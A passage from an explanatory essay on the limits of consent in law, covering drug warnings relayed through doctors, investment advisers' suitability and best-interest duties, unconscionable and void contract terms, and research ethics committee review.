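Somatics's lawyer told the California judges that Himes's doctor had never read anything the company sent him. Groban left open whether the doctor's failure to read the warnings would defeat Himes's claim. If it did, a manufacturer could escape liability for a bad warning by proving that the doctor ignored its warnings. Sterling had similarly tried to blame Cornish's doctors.

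A study of Propulsid (generic name cisapride), the drug in the West Virginia case, directly tested whether doctors act on the warnings they receive. In June 1998 the manufacturer strengthened the drug's label and wrote to doctors across the United States, warning them not to give it to people with certain illnesses or on certain other medicines, because it could fatally disturb the heartbeat. *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (Smalley et al., 2000) compared prescriptions at three sites in the year before the warning and the year after. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell only from 26 to 24 per cent at the first site, from 60 to 58 at the second, and from 30 to 28 at the third. Some doctors may have decided that the benefit justified the risk, but it is more likely that many had missed the letter, forgotten it, or not known what else their patients were taking.

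Doctors who know about a risk may not mention it. Tarn and colleagues (2006), in *Physician Communication When Prescribing New Medications*, analysed recordings of 185 appointments at which American doctors prescribed a new drug, and found that the doctors discussed side-effects for only 35 per cent of the drugs. A warning can still protect a patient who never hears it, if it leads the doctor to choose another drug or order an eye test. But it can't help her make her own choice, which was Groban's reason for counting the patient's decision.

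Doctors may also not be fully independent of the companies whose warnings they receive. In *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns*, DeJong and colleagues (2016) matched American doctors' prescriptions with public records of industry payments. Doctors who had accepted even one meal from a company promoting a drug prescribed that drug more often than doctors who had accepted none, though the meals cost less than $20 on average. The study does not prove that the meals caused this, since doctors who already liked a drug may have been more willing to attend. It also does not show that the extra prescriptions harmed anyone. Still, a doctor who learns about a drug over lunch with its sales representative may hear more about its benefits than its risks, and the law usually treats a warning to that doctor as a warning to the patient.

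## When must an adviser do more than disclose and obtain a signature?

The law lets doctors receive warnings on their patients' behalf partly because doctors owe those patients duties. Such duties matter even more for financial advisers, because many earn a commission from the company whose product they recommend. Telling the client about the commission is a weak remedy, since in the coin-jar experiment disclosure led advisers with a conflict of interest to exaggerate more. Lawmakers have therefore given investment firms duties that become stricter the more a client relies on the firm.

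| Duty | What the firm must find out | What it must decide | What the client's agreement can excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale on the client's instruction | Nothing about the client | Whether the product is simple enough to sell this way | Any mismatch between product and client |
| Appropriateness test | The client's knowledge and experience | Whether the client can understand the risks | A failed test, once the firm has given a warning |
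| Suitability duty | Also the client's finances, aims and tolerance for loss | Whether the product fits the client | Nothing, if the firm recommends the product |
| Best-interest duty | Also the alternatives and the firm's own conflicts | Whether the advice puts the client first | Nothing, if the firm recommends the product |
| Product rules | Which kinds of customer the product suits | Whether to sell it, and to whom | Little, because the firm decides before it meets the client |

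Suppose Ruth, a retired teacher of 72, has €150,000 in savings and may need most of it for a care home within three years. Her bank sells a five-year note for €100,000. It pays €6,000 a year and returns the €100,000 at the end, unless a share index has by then fallen by more than 40 per cent. In that case Ruth bears the whole fall, so if the index halves she gets back €50,000. The company that issues the note pays the bank €3,000 for selling it.

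### Buying without advice

In the European Union, most of these duties come from MiFID II, a directive on investment services that has applied since 2018. Article 25 lets firms carry out some orders without asking the client anything. The client must have initiated the order, and the firm must have warned her that it will not check whether the product is appropriate for her. The product must also be "non-complex", such as a listed share or an ordinary investment fund.

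Ruth cannot buy the note this way, because its repayment depends on a derivative linked to the index. But she could put all €150,000 into one company's shares. The rule sorts products by how hard they are to understand, and a share is easy to understand even though it can lose all its value.

To sell Ruth the note without advising her, the bank must apply the appropriateness test. The bank asks about her education, her former profession, which investments she knows, and how often and for how long she has traded them. If she has only held savings accounts, the bank will probably conclude that she doesn't understand the risks, and must then warn her. She may still ask to go ahead, and the bank may agree. The EU's detailed rules, which Britain kept when it left the Union and publishes as *Section 3 Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, require the bank to record the warning, her request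 and whether it agreed. If she refuses to answer the questions, the bank must warn her that it can't judge whether the note is appropriate for her, and may then sell it to her.

The test covers only understanding. A retired derivatives trader with Ruth's savings and the same need for a care home would pass it and get no warning, although the loss would hurt him just as much.

### Buying on advice

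Once the bank recommends the note, the suitability duty applies. The adviser must also ask about Ruth's income, assets and regular commitments, how long she can leave the money invested, what it is for, and how much risk she will accept. The recommendation must serve her objectives, she must be able to afford the possible losses, and she must have the knowledge to understand the risks. The note meets none of these conditions. Her money would be tied up for five years when she may need it in three, and she can't afford to lose half of it.

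The bank must not recommend the note, and Ruth's signature would not change that. If she won't describe her finances, the bank must not recommend anything. It also must not recommend the least bad product on its list if none is suitable. When it gives advice, it must explain in writing how the advice fits her circumstances, normally before she buys. Ruth could still ask to buy the note without advice, and the bank would then apply the appropriateness test and its warning instead.

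Now suppose Ruth has €800,000 and won't need any of it for ten years, and the adviser has taught her how the note works. A €50,000 note might be suitable, and so might a similar note with lower charges that pays the bank a smaller commission. If the adviser only had to recommend something suitable, either would be allowed, but a best-interest duty requires the adviser to compare them and not to choose the more expensive one because it pays the bank more.

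Since June 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest has required American brokers to do more than disclose. A broker must have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the retail customer's best interest, must consider its cost and the reasonably available alternatives, and must not put the firm's interests first. The customer can't waive these duties. But they apply when the broker makes the recommendation, and brokers generally don't have to monitor the account afterwards.

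Australian financial advisers have had to act in their clients' best interests since 2013. The statute lists steps that protect an adviser who takes them, including finding out the client's objectives, investigating products that might meet them, and asking for more information if what the client has given seems incomplete. If the adviser's interests conflict with the client's, the adviser must put the client's first. The same reforms banned most commissions on investment advice.

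MiFID II falls between suitability and these stricter duties. It gives firms a general duty to act in the client's best interests, and its detailed rules require advisers to assess whether an equivalent product could meet the client's needs, taking account of cost and complexity. The detailed rules don't explicitly require the adviser to recommend the cheaper product.

### Deciding who may buy a product

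Other duties apply before Ruth walks into the bank. Under Australia's design and distribution obligations, in force since October 2021, the issuer of a financial product must publish a description of the customers the product is likely to suit. The issuer and its sellers must take reasonable steps to keep sales within that group. An issuer might describe the buyers of Ruth's note as people who can leave the money alone for five years and afford to lose half of it. A bank that marketed the note to everyone over 70 with savings would then be in breach, even if they all signed a risk warning. MiFID II also requires firms to identify a target market.

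The UK's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 for products still on sale, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must check that the price is reasonable for what the customer gets, test whether customers understand what they are told, and avoid causing foreseeable harm. The duty also covers sales made without advice, so a bank could not defend selling an overpriced investment simply by saying that the customer chose it.

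At the extreme, a regulator can ban the sale of a product to ordinary customers, even if they agree to the risk. ESMA did this in 2018 with binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on a price.

### Europe's attempt to raise the standard

In May 2023 the European Commission proposed the Retail Investment Strategy, which would have changed MiFID II and four other directives. A specific best-interest test would have required advisers to consider a range of products, recommend the most cost-efficient of those that suited the client, and include at least one that didn't make the client pay for unneeded extra features. The Commission also wanted to ban commissions on sales without advice.

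The European Parliament's *EU strategy for retail investors* records that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, removed the commission ban from their positions in 2024. They dropped the best-interest test when they agreed on a joint text on 18 December 2025. According to the Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL, the text instead had a recital (an explanatory passage) restating the existing duty to act honestly, fairly and professionally in clients' best interests. EFAMA, the fund industry's association, had argued in its *Retail Investment Strategy* that the test considered only cost and overlapped with the suitability assessment. The two did overlap, but the best-interest test would have required advisers to act on the cost comparison that MiFID II only requires them to make.

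What remained was a set of narrower rules:

- **Value for money.** Firms would add up everything an investor pays and ask whether it was justified and proportionate. They would compare funds with a group of similar products, and insurance-based investments with benchmarks set by regulators. According to CMS's *EU Retail Investment Strategy*, a product that failed should not go on sale.
- **Commissions.** A payment from a product's issuer would have to bring the client a "tangible benefit", and the firm would have to show its cost separately from other charges. Member states could still ban such payments.
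- **Simple products.** An adviser recommending a diversified, non-complex and cost-efficient product would not have to check the client's knowledge and experience, as CMS's *Political agreement on the Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) explains.

The last change would have let advisers rely on a safer product instead of on the client's understanding. That makes sense for a cheap fund holding thousands of companies' shares, because misunderstanding the details is unlikely to harm the client much. But such a fund can fall by a third in a year, so Ruth's adviser would still have had to ask when she needed the money.

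ESMA and EIOPA (2024), the EU securities and insurance regulators that were to run the value-for-money rules, warned that lawmakers were weakening the Commission's simpler plan for European benchmarks. They objected to adding national benchmarks and to letting companies choose the products they would be compared with. A company with that choice can usually make its own product look like better value by picking more expensive ones for comparison.

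National ambassadors approved the final text on 5 June 2026 (Roux, 2026, *EU retail investment deal approved by national ambassadors*). Parliament rejected the directive on 12 November by 300 votes to 286, although its consent had seemed a formality. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte*, a German news report, quotes opponents with nearly opposite complaints. The Social Democrat René Repasi said the text would have overloaded consumers with information and lacked a commission ban. The conservative Markus Ferber objected to more layers of regulation.

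Most of the votes against the directive came from the Left, the Greens and the Social Democrats, many of whom wanted tougher rules. Austria's Social Democrats said they could not support a text without a commission ban or a best-interest test (SPÖ, 2026). The fund industry had also asked Parliament to vote the directive down, and Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a lobbyist's newsletter, presents the rejection as the industry's victory. The investors' group BETTER FINANCE thought even the weakened deal was better than the existing law. On protection alone, it was probably right, since the vote left advisers free to earn commissions under the old rules and removed the new check on poor-value products.

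The directive could still survive. It is now with the Council, which could seek changes, according to *Plenary round-up* (2026) from EPRS, Parliament's research service. Parliament did adopt the package's other half, a regulation that adds a "Product at a glance" section to the key information document. For now, the EU has improved the disclosure without changing the duties.

### Do the duties change what people buy?

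The best evidence comes from American variable annuities, which are insurance contracts whose value depends on investments and which can provide an income in retirement. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling the expensive ones. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) estimated that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

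They then studied a US Labor Department rule that would have required brokers to act as fiduciaries, putting clients first, when advising on retirement accounts. The department proposed the rule in April 2015 and issued the final version a year later. InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* reports that between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016, sales of all variable annuities fell by 19 per cent, from $32 billion to $26 billion, while sales of high-expense ones fell by 52 per cent. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, so most of this change came from firms preparing for a duty that never fully took effect.

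Other things could have reduced annuity sales that year, but a general slump alone would not explain why sales of the expensive products fell so much more. The sales figures do not show what the people who didn't buy did with their money. Some may have found a cheaper investment, and others may have left it in the bank.

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), by Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi, compares sales of deferred annuities in American states where courts already held brokers to a fiduciary duty with sales in states where they did not. Where the duty applied, clients bought annuities with risk-adjusted returns about a quarter of a percentage point higher a year. On $100,000 invested for twenty years, the difference between annual returns of 4 and 4.25 per cent is nearly $11,000.

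In that study, Bhattacharya and colleagues also concluded that most of the gain in returns came from the duty directly restraining bad advice. This addresses a common worry that returns rise only because compliance costs drive some brokers out of business, leaving fewer people to give advice. Both studies concern annuities, where commissions are high and products are hard to compare, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

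A statutory duty can also have little effect on what advisers do. In 2018 the Australian regulator ASIC published a review of 200 client files from the country's five largest banking and financial groups, which owned both advice businesses and investment products. ASIC checked whether advice to switch to the group's own products met the best-interest duty. In 75 per cent of the files, the adviser had not shown that it did. ASIC thought 10 per cent of the advice was likely to leave the client significantly worse off.

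Many of the failures were failures to investigate or record, so some of those clients may still have received sensible advice. But the review found that about two-thirds of clients' money went into the groups' own products, even though most products on their approved lists came from other companies. Employers' interests still seemed to influence advice strongly five years after the duty came in. The review didn't compare this advice with advice from before 2013, so it can't show whether the duty had improved it.

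### The case against stricter duties

Stricter duties cost money, and clients eventually pay. *The RIS reality check* (Stepnitzka, 2026), written from inside the fund industry, says Europe was building "a compliance machine, not an investment culture". Its best example is the key information document. The main rules on the document's purpose take up barely three pages, but the technical rules on producing it run to nearly 50. Stepnitzka expected value-for-money tests to follow the same pattern, especially for a fund sold inside an insurance policy, which would face two different tests.

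This criticism is fair to make of the text that Parliament rejected, but it is weaker against duties in general, because some of the complexity came from compromises over simpler rules. A ban on commissions, for example, needs no test of whether each commission brings a tangible benefit.

Banning commissions can leave people with little to invest without advice. The Netherlands and Britain banned commissions on investment advice in 2013, so clients there pay for advice directly. If advice costs €1,500, it takes 1 per cent of a €150,000 investment but 15 per cent of a €10,000 one, and the smaller saver may reasonably go without. Commissions make this problem harder to see because clients pay them through the product's charges, and those who invest more subsidise those who invest less. Renew Europe's *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), a statement from the liberal group in the European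 Parliament, says that more than 70 per cent of EU citizens have never invested in financial products. A rule that improves advice for current clients could still leave this larger group without any advice.

One reply is to ask less of the adviser when less can go wrong. The EU tried this by waiving the knowledge check. In December 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published rules for a different approach, "targeted support", due to start in April 2026. A firm can suggest a product or course of action designed for a group of people in similar circumstances, such as savers with a lot of cash and no investments, without fully assessing each person. The suggestion will suit some members of the group badly, but many of them would otherwise have had no help.

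The charge of paternalism applies mainly to product bans and strict sales limits, because only they take the choice away. Suitability and best-interest duties limit what an adviser may recommend, but Ruth can still ignore the advice and buy the note herself. Wealthier or more experienced clients can also ask for "professional" status, after which the firm may assume that they understand the products it covers. They must meet two of three criteria, one of which is a portfolio above €500,000. The rejected directive would have halved that figure, although wealth is poor evidence that someone understands a derivative. A retired bank employee with €300,000 and a year's relevant work in finance could then have given up protections designed for people like Ruth.

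Box-ticking is a harder problem, because firms can usually prove they asked a question more easily than they can prove the advice was good. A bank can give every client the same questionnaire and keep perfect records while steering them all to its own products. Records can also be too poor to show whether anybody thought about the client, as ASIC found. Regulators can respond by examining results, for instance by having independent experts assess the advice, but this is slow and expensive, so they can do it only for a sample.

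### What is in the client's interest?

Any adviser who owes a duty to an individual client needs some understanding of that client's interests. US regulators chose not to define "best interest" in Regulation Best Interest, so its meaning depends on the circumstances. The EU's rules give more detail on how to gather the information. Firms must use questions that clients are likely to understand, check that their risk-profiling tools work, and look for obvious inconsistencies. A firm that gives advice through an automated system remains fully responsible for the assessment.

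But the firm may rely on the client's answers unless it knows, or ought to know, that they are plainly wrong or incomplete. Ruth might tick "medium risk" because it sounds sensible, though she has never seen her savings fall by a third. She might say she wants income and not mention the care home, because nobody asked and she dislikes thinking about it. An adviser could then recommend the note in good faith.

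An adviser sometimes needs to know a preference that the client has not yet formed. Ruth may want both a secure old age and something to leave her grandchildren, and may never have considered how much of one she would give up for the other. The adviser must either help her decide or guess what she would choose. Value-for-money tests avoid this problem by assessing cost, which nearly every client wants to be lower. But a cheap five-year product is still wrong for someone who needs the money in three years.

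The rules for representatives treat this question separately from comprehension. If Ruth's daughter manages her investments for her, the firm must assess the daughter's knowledge and experience, because the daughter has to understand the product. The firm must still consider Ruth's own finances and objectives.

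## When does the law refuse to honour a consumer's agreement?

If Ruth ignores her adviser and buys the note, the contract normally binds her. But courts and legislatures sometimes refuse to enforce what a customer has signed.

Courts refuse to enforce some terms in standard forms partly because it is unclear whether the customer agreed to them. Hardly anyone who rents a car reads the small print, so it is hard to say that a customer who signs the form has agreed to clause 23. Courts still largely follow an approach proposed in 1960 by Karl Llewellyn, the law professor who led the drafting of America's Uniform Commercial Code, according to Hillman and Rachlinski (2002), in *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age*. Under this approach, the customer specifically agrees to the general type of deal and the few terms the parties discussed, such as the price. She gives only blanket assent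 to everything else, which covers "any not unreasonable or indecent terms the seller may have on his form", provided they don't undercut what she specifically agreed to. She has therefore accepted a clause about returning the car with a full tank, but not one that caps the "unlimited mileage" she was promised at 100 miles.

Llewellyn did not want to abolish standard forms, and few scholars do. Whitford (1995), in *Contract Law and the Control of Standardised Terms in Consumer Contracts*, points out that without them a large company would have to let each salesperson negotiate its legal risks. It also could not easily sell at a fixed price, because its costs would vary between contracts.

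### Unconscionability

Between 1957 and 1962, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on instalments from the Walker-Thomas furniture store in Washington. She was raising seven children on $218 a month from the government, and the back of her last contract listed that income and the name of her social worker. She had reduced her debt to $164 when the store sold her a stereo for $514.95. She soon fell behind on her payments, and the store tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957.

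The store relied on a clause that spread each payment across all the items a customer still owed money on. Suppose a customer owes $100 on a bed and $400 on a stereo she bought later, and pays $50 a month. If the money went to the older debt first, she would own the bed after two months. Under the clause, $10 of each payment goes to the bed and $40 to the stereo, so she finishes paying for both on the same day. Until then, the store can repossess both.

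The local appeals court condemned the store's conduct but thought it had no power to help Williams. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), Judge J. Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit held that courts may refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. He described unconscionability as an absence of meaningful choice for one party, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. He sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Williams's contract met this test. Judge Danaher, dissenting, thought Williams had fully understood her position, and warned that many poor customers need credit from shops that take a large risk in giving it.

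The law professor Arthur Leff later named the two halves of the test procedural and substantive unconscionability. The first concerns how the firm obtained the agreement, for instance through hidden clauses, pressure or a lack of alternatives. The second concerns the terms themselves. Many American courts look for both but weigh them on a sliding scale, so the harsher the term, the less evidence the customer needs of an unfair process. Suppose a gym's contract makes members who cancel pay for six more months. A court would probably enforce this clause if the gym printed it above the signature, but might not if the gym hid it on page nine. If the clause demanded twenty more years of fees, the customer would need to prove much less about how the gym presented it.

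In 2020, the Supreme Court of Canada applied a similar two-part test to a contract between Uber and David Heller, who delivered food for UberEats in Ontario. Heller was a worker, not a consumer, but he had as little say over the terms. According to the court's *Case in Brief* (2020), he had to click to accept a long standard contract or not drive for the company. The contract sent disputes to arbitration in the Netherlands, for which he would have to pay US$14,500 up front, according to the law firm Lerners' commentary *Heller v. Uber in the SCC, Part 3*. The contract did not state this cost.

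The majority held the clause invalid because the parties had unequal bargaining power and the bargain was improvident, meaning that it unduly favoured the stronger party or harmed the weaker one. Girgis (2020) explains that the unfairness need not be gross, but it must exist when the parties make the contract, so a fair deal that later turns out badly does not qualify. Justice Brown also found the clause invalid, but on the ground that it denied Heller access to justice. That reason seems to apply even to a driver who had read the clause carefully and understood the cost. Justice Côté dissented, arguing that courts should respect an agreement to arbitrate.

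### Protections that a signature cannot remove

Unconscionability protects people only if they go to court, and they can rarely be sure of winning. McCoy notes in *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (2025) that American judges are reluctant to strike down terms on this ground and that most consumers can't afford to sue. Many contracts also require customers to take disputes to private arbitration and forbid them to bring class actions. The US Supreme Court upheld this combination in 2011.

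The European Union's Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 gives courts more guidance. A term that the consumer did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, such as one that lets the firm change the contract without a valid reason. The list is only a guide, so a court may uphold a term that appears on it or strike down one that doesn't. Courts generally cannot use the directive to review the price or the main subject of the contract if the firm has stated them plainly.

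European judges must also look for unfair terms even when the consumer has not complained. In a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2012, a Spanish judge had cut the late-payment interest on a car loan from 29 per cent to 19 per cent. The Court of Justice held that national judges must be able to raise the issue themselves, but that they must strike out an unfair term instead of softening it. If courts only reduced excessive charges to a reasonable level, lenders would risk little by including them.

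Other protections are non-waivable, meaning they stay in force even if the protected person agrees to give them up. A worker who willingly accepts less than the minimum wage can still claim the difference. If workers could waive the minimum, employers could make the waiver a condition of every job. Most American states similarly require landlords to keep rented homes fit to live in. In Massachusetts, a lease cannot take away a tenant's right to pay for a necessary repair and deduct the cost from the rent, according to Florencia Marotta-Wurgler's review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship.

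The law also limits what patients can agree to. When Hugo Tunkl entered a University of California hospital, he signed a form releasing it from liability for its staff's negligence. A jury found that he knew, or should have known, what the form meant. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's supreme court still held the release void, because the hospital provided an essential service to the public, its patients could not bargain over the form, and they had to place themselves under its control. The court did not forbid all waivers, so one for a ski race might still be valid. Under the *Tunkl* rule, Jerry Canterbury could have accepted the one per cent risk of paralysis that came with a careful operation, but he could not have signed away his surgeon's duty to be careful.

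Cooling-off periods are milder, because they let people agree to anything but give them time to change their minds. Under a US Federal Trade Commission rule, someone who buys from a door-to-door seller has three business days to cancel, and the seller must explain this right orally and in writing. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online and doorstep purchases.

A cooling-off period helps when the problem is the salesperson's presence. Hillman and Rachlinski describe how a buyer who stops to read the form can seem to be accusing a friendly agent of dishonesty, and that awkwardness ends when the agent leaves. The period does little about a clause that matters only when the product breaks two years later, because the buyer has no reason to regret it in the first fortnight. It is also useless for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as an operation.

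### Do banned terms raise prices?

Economists object that protecting consumers costs sellers money, which they recover by raising prices or refusing to serve risky customers. Danaher had this worry about credit for poor families. Whether a rule helps buyers depends on what a better term costs the seller to offer (*c*) and what it is worth to the average buyer (*v*).

Suppose a two-year warranty on a washing machine costs the shop $10 per customer and is worth $30 to the average buyer. If buyers compare warranties, shops will offer it without any law, because people will pay $10 more for it. If buyers see only prices, a shop that offers the warranty looks $10 more expensive and loses business, so no shop offers it. Whitford calls this a "lemon equilibrium", and it can occur even when sellers compete fiercely on price. A law requiring the warranty would then leave the average buyer $20 better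 off. But if the warranty cost $30 and was worth only $10, the same law would leave that buyer $20 worse off, assuming the shop passed on the full cost.

Competition therefore does not justify a term that buyers don't notice. Even if a few buyers read carefully, they may not force firms to offer everyone better terms. Whitford points out that a firm can satisfy those customers by waiving the harsh terms for people who complain, without improving its contract. In his study of new-car warranties, sellers often made free repairs after the warranty had expired, but only for customers they wanted to keep. This favours assertive people, and a customer who reads the form and concludes she has no rights may never ask for an exception.

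These arguments show why unread terms may be bad, but a lawmaker still has to judge whether *v* exceeds *c* for a particular term. Some cases are fairly easy. A landlord can usually mend a leaking roof for less than the damage it would otherwise do, so a clause excusing him from liability probably saves him less than it costs his tenants. It is much harder to say whether the security Walker-Thomas demanded from its customers lowered the price of their credit enough to be worth it.

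### The Restatement's bargain

In 2012 the American Law Institute asked the law professors Oren Bar-Gill, Omri Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler to set out how courts handle consumer contracts. Ben-Shahar was a critic of mandated disclosure, and Marotta-Wurgler had helped to show how few shoppers look at software licences. The Institute's members approved the result in 2022, and it appeared in 2024 as the Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts.

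Berman (2020), in *A Critique of Consumer Advocacy Against the Restatement of the Law*, describes the draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts as a "grand bargain". Firms can easily make their standard terms part of the contract, as long as the consumer agrees to the deal after reasonable notice of the terms and a chance to read them. In exchange, courts are supposed to scrutinise those terms more strictly for unconscionability and deception. Weise (2025) quotes an official comment acknowledging that procedures "designed to achieve informed consent" would be of relatively little value to consumers. Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler (2025), in *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, prefer stronger controls for the same reason.

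The three professors originally wanted to treat salient terms differently from other terms. McCoy, who advised on the project, explains that a term was salient if it affected the decisions of a substantial number of consumers, as the total price usually does. The professors expected competition to restrain salient terms, so courts could never have found them unconscionable. Small print that few people considered would automatically have counted as procedurally unfair, even if the customer had signed it. Critics replied that consumers would need expensive market evidence to prove that a term was not salient, and doubted that competition could restrain a harsh term that every firm in an industry used. The Institute dropped the idea, and consumers can now challenge any term.

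Consumer advocates still thought the bargain gave firms too much. Public Citizen's *ALI’s Proposed Restatement of Consumer Contracts* predicted that judges would readily find that consumers had agreed but remain reluctant to strike terms down. McCoy doubts that the final text will bring injured consumers much relief. Business groups disliked it too, and the American Tort Reform Association's *Controversial Restatement Adopted by American Law Institute* (2022) accused the Institute of trying to expand liability.

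The advocates are right that the exchange is uneven, because easy contract formation helps the firm in every contract it makes, while court review of the terms helps only the few customers who bring a dispute. Strict notice rules can also be useful even when nobody reads the notice. Bar-Gill and colleagues suggest that after the Supreme Court restricted the use of unconscionability against arbitration clauses, lower courts began to demand clearer disclosure so that they could still strike some of those clauses down. But for most consumers, stricter notice would probably just add another box to tick. McCoy notes that other countries commonly have lists of terms that courts presume to be unfair. Such a list would not depend on the customer's attention or a judge's broad discretion.

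### Void terms that people still obey

Even a clear ban may fail if firms keep printing the banned term. In *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2017), Meirav Furth-Matzkin examined 70 Massachusetts leases and found at least one unenforceable clause in 73 per cent of them. In her survey of tenants, about half of those who had a problem with their rental consulted the lease about it. People who skip the terms before signing may therefore rely on them later as a guide to their rights.

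Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, tested how such terms affect tenants. Massachusetts residents imagined renting a flat in Boston and signed one of three leases. In the first, the landlord accepted liability for negligence. The second did not mention it, and in the third the landlord disclaimed it, which state law forbids. Participants then imagined that rain had come through a leaking roof and ruined their television, two months after they had complained about the leak and the landlord had done nothing. The law requires the landlord to pay for the damage. The table combines results from three experiments, with 397, 105 and 405 participants.

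| Response | Lease accepts liability | Lease silent | Lease contains void disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay for the damage without contacting the landlord | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| Said the landlord had to pay, with a $2 bonus for the right answer | 89% | 72% | 32% |
| Searched the web before answering that question | 66% | 91% | 57% |
| Expected to win in court | 75% | 52% | 25% |
| Expected to win in court after learning the law | 88% | 82% | 74% |

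The void clause misled people and made them less likely to check. Only 52 per cent of those who read it and still searched the web reached the right answer. A plain statement of the law largely corrected the problem, but the researchers provided it exactly when participants needed it, which a general leaflet would not do.

The participants had no real television to replace, and most who searched spent ten minutes or less. But evidence from actual jobs supports the same conclusion. *Deterring Unenforceable Terms* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes a national survey of American workers whose contracts barred them from joining a competitor. About 40 per cent said the clause had been a factor in turning down a competitor's offer, and the figure was roughly the same in states where such clauses have no legal force.

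*Leases as Forms* (Hoffman and Strezhnev, 2022) studied about 170,000 Philadelphia leases and found that unenforceable terms were widespread there too. Leases for expensive homes in richer, whiter areas were more likely to contain them, so landlords do not seem to reserve them for the tenants least able to object. Wilf-Townsend also cites research showing that organisations often keep using a liability waiver after a court has struck it down.

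Landlords have little reason to stop using unenforceable clauses. If a tenant challenges the clause, the court ignores it and the landlord is no worse off than if he had left it out. If the tenant believes it, the landlord saves the cost of a television. Wilf-Townsend would therefore penalise firms that put clearly unenforceable terms in mass contracts. A large landlord can pay a lawyer once to check a lease that thousands of tenants will sign, whereas each tenant would have to pay for their own advice. Limiting the penalty to clearly unenforceable terms matters because a firm often cannot know in advance how a court will apply a vague test such as unconscionability. The penalty would work best for terms that a statute or an earlier ruling has already declared void.

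## When must a committee approve before anyone is asked?

In medical research, an ethics committee must approve a study before researchers may invite anyone to join. If the committee says no, nobody gets the chance to consent, including people who would gladly have taken part. Courts, by contrast, usually examine an unfair contract only after the customer has signed it.

### Why consent was not enough

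In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published an article about 22 studies he considered unethical or questionable. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients and told them only that they would receive "some cells". In another, researchers infected children with hepatitis at an institution for the intellectually disabled. The parents had agreed, but Beecher found no record of what anyone had told them about the dangers. He thought that patients who trust their doctor will agree to almost anything the doctor asks. He therefore doubted that consent could prevent such studies, and considered conscientious researchers a more reliable safeguard.

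Six years later, the exposure of the Tuskegee syphilis study made it hard to rely on researchers' consciences. Since 1932 the US Public Health Service had been following about 400 Black men with syphilis in rural Alabama to see how the disease progressed untreated. Its doctors told the men they were getting treatment for "bad blood" and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure. In 1969 a panel mostly of doctors reviewed the study and let it continue. It ended only in 1972, after the Associated Press exposed it.

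The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had already adopted committee review as policy in 1966, according to *Purpose and Function of IRBs* (Karp, 2012). After Tuskegee, Congress set up a national commission, whose Belmont Report (1979) named three principles for research: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Consent mainly serves respect for persons. A signature can't show that a risk is worth taking, or that researchers chose their subjects fairly and not because they were poor and easy to find. Fifteen other federal agencies joined the health department (HHS) in adopting a single set of rules, the Common Rule, in 1991 (AmeriCorps, 2022).

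### What the committee checks

HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) contains the current criteria. Suppose researchers want to give 200 people with severe asthma either a new drug or a placebo and examine each person's lungs three times with a tube passed down the windpipe.

The committee first asks whether the researchers have minimised the risks. Two examinations might answer the research question as well as three, and some patients may need one anyway for their own care. The committee also considers the study's design, because if 200 people are too few to show whether the drug works, all of them will run a risk for nothing.

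The committee then asks whether the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the likely benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. It counts only the risks that the study adds, so it leaves out the side effects of an inhaler that patients would use anyway. But if the study takes that inhaler away from the placebo group, any extra asthma attacks count as a risk of the research. The committee is not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the results, such as their influence on public policy.

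The committee must check that participants are selected fairly. If the researchers plan to recruit only at a free clinic for a drug that its patients could never afford, the committee should ask why. It must also check that the researchers will seek consent properly, protect privacy and, where appropriate, monitor the data for signs of harm. Regulations bar the consent form from asking participants to give up their right to sue for negligence, a protection that Hugo Tunkl had to win in court.

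A committee has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. Members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. The hospital's managers can block a study the committee has approved, but they can't approve one it has rejected. Researchers need the committee's agreement to change an approved study, except to remove an immediate danger. The committee can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

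All this happens before recruitment, so even a patient who misunderstands the asthma trial is being asked to join a study that other people have judged reasonable. That is why some of Beskow and Weinfurt's experts would require less comprehension. But the committee judges the risks for a whole group. Consent has to cover what the committee can't know about individual patients, such as that one dreads the lung examination or that another is about to start a job she would lose if she fell ill.

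### Research without consent

A committee may waive consent altogether if the study poses no more than minimal risk (roughly that of daily life or a routine check-up), the researchers show that they could not practicably do it otherwise, and the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must tell people about the study afterwards. A typical case is a search through 50,000 old medical records, many of them belonging to patients who have moved or died. The committee can't overrule patients who were asked for general permission to store and reuse their identifiable data and refused.

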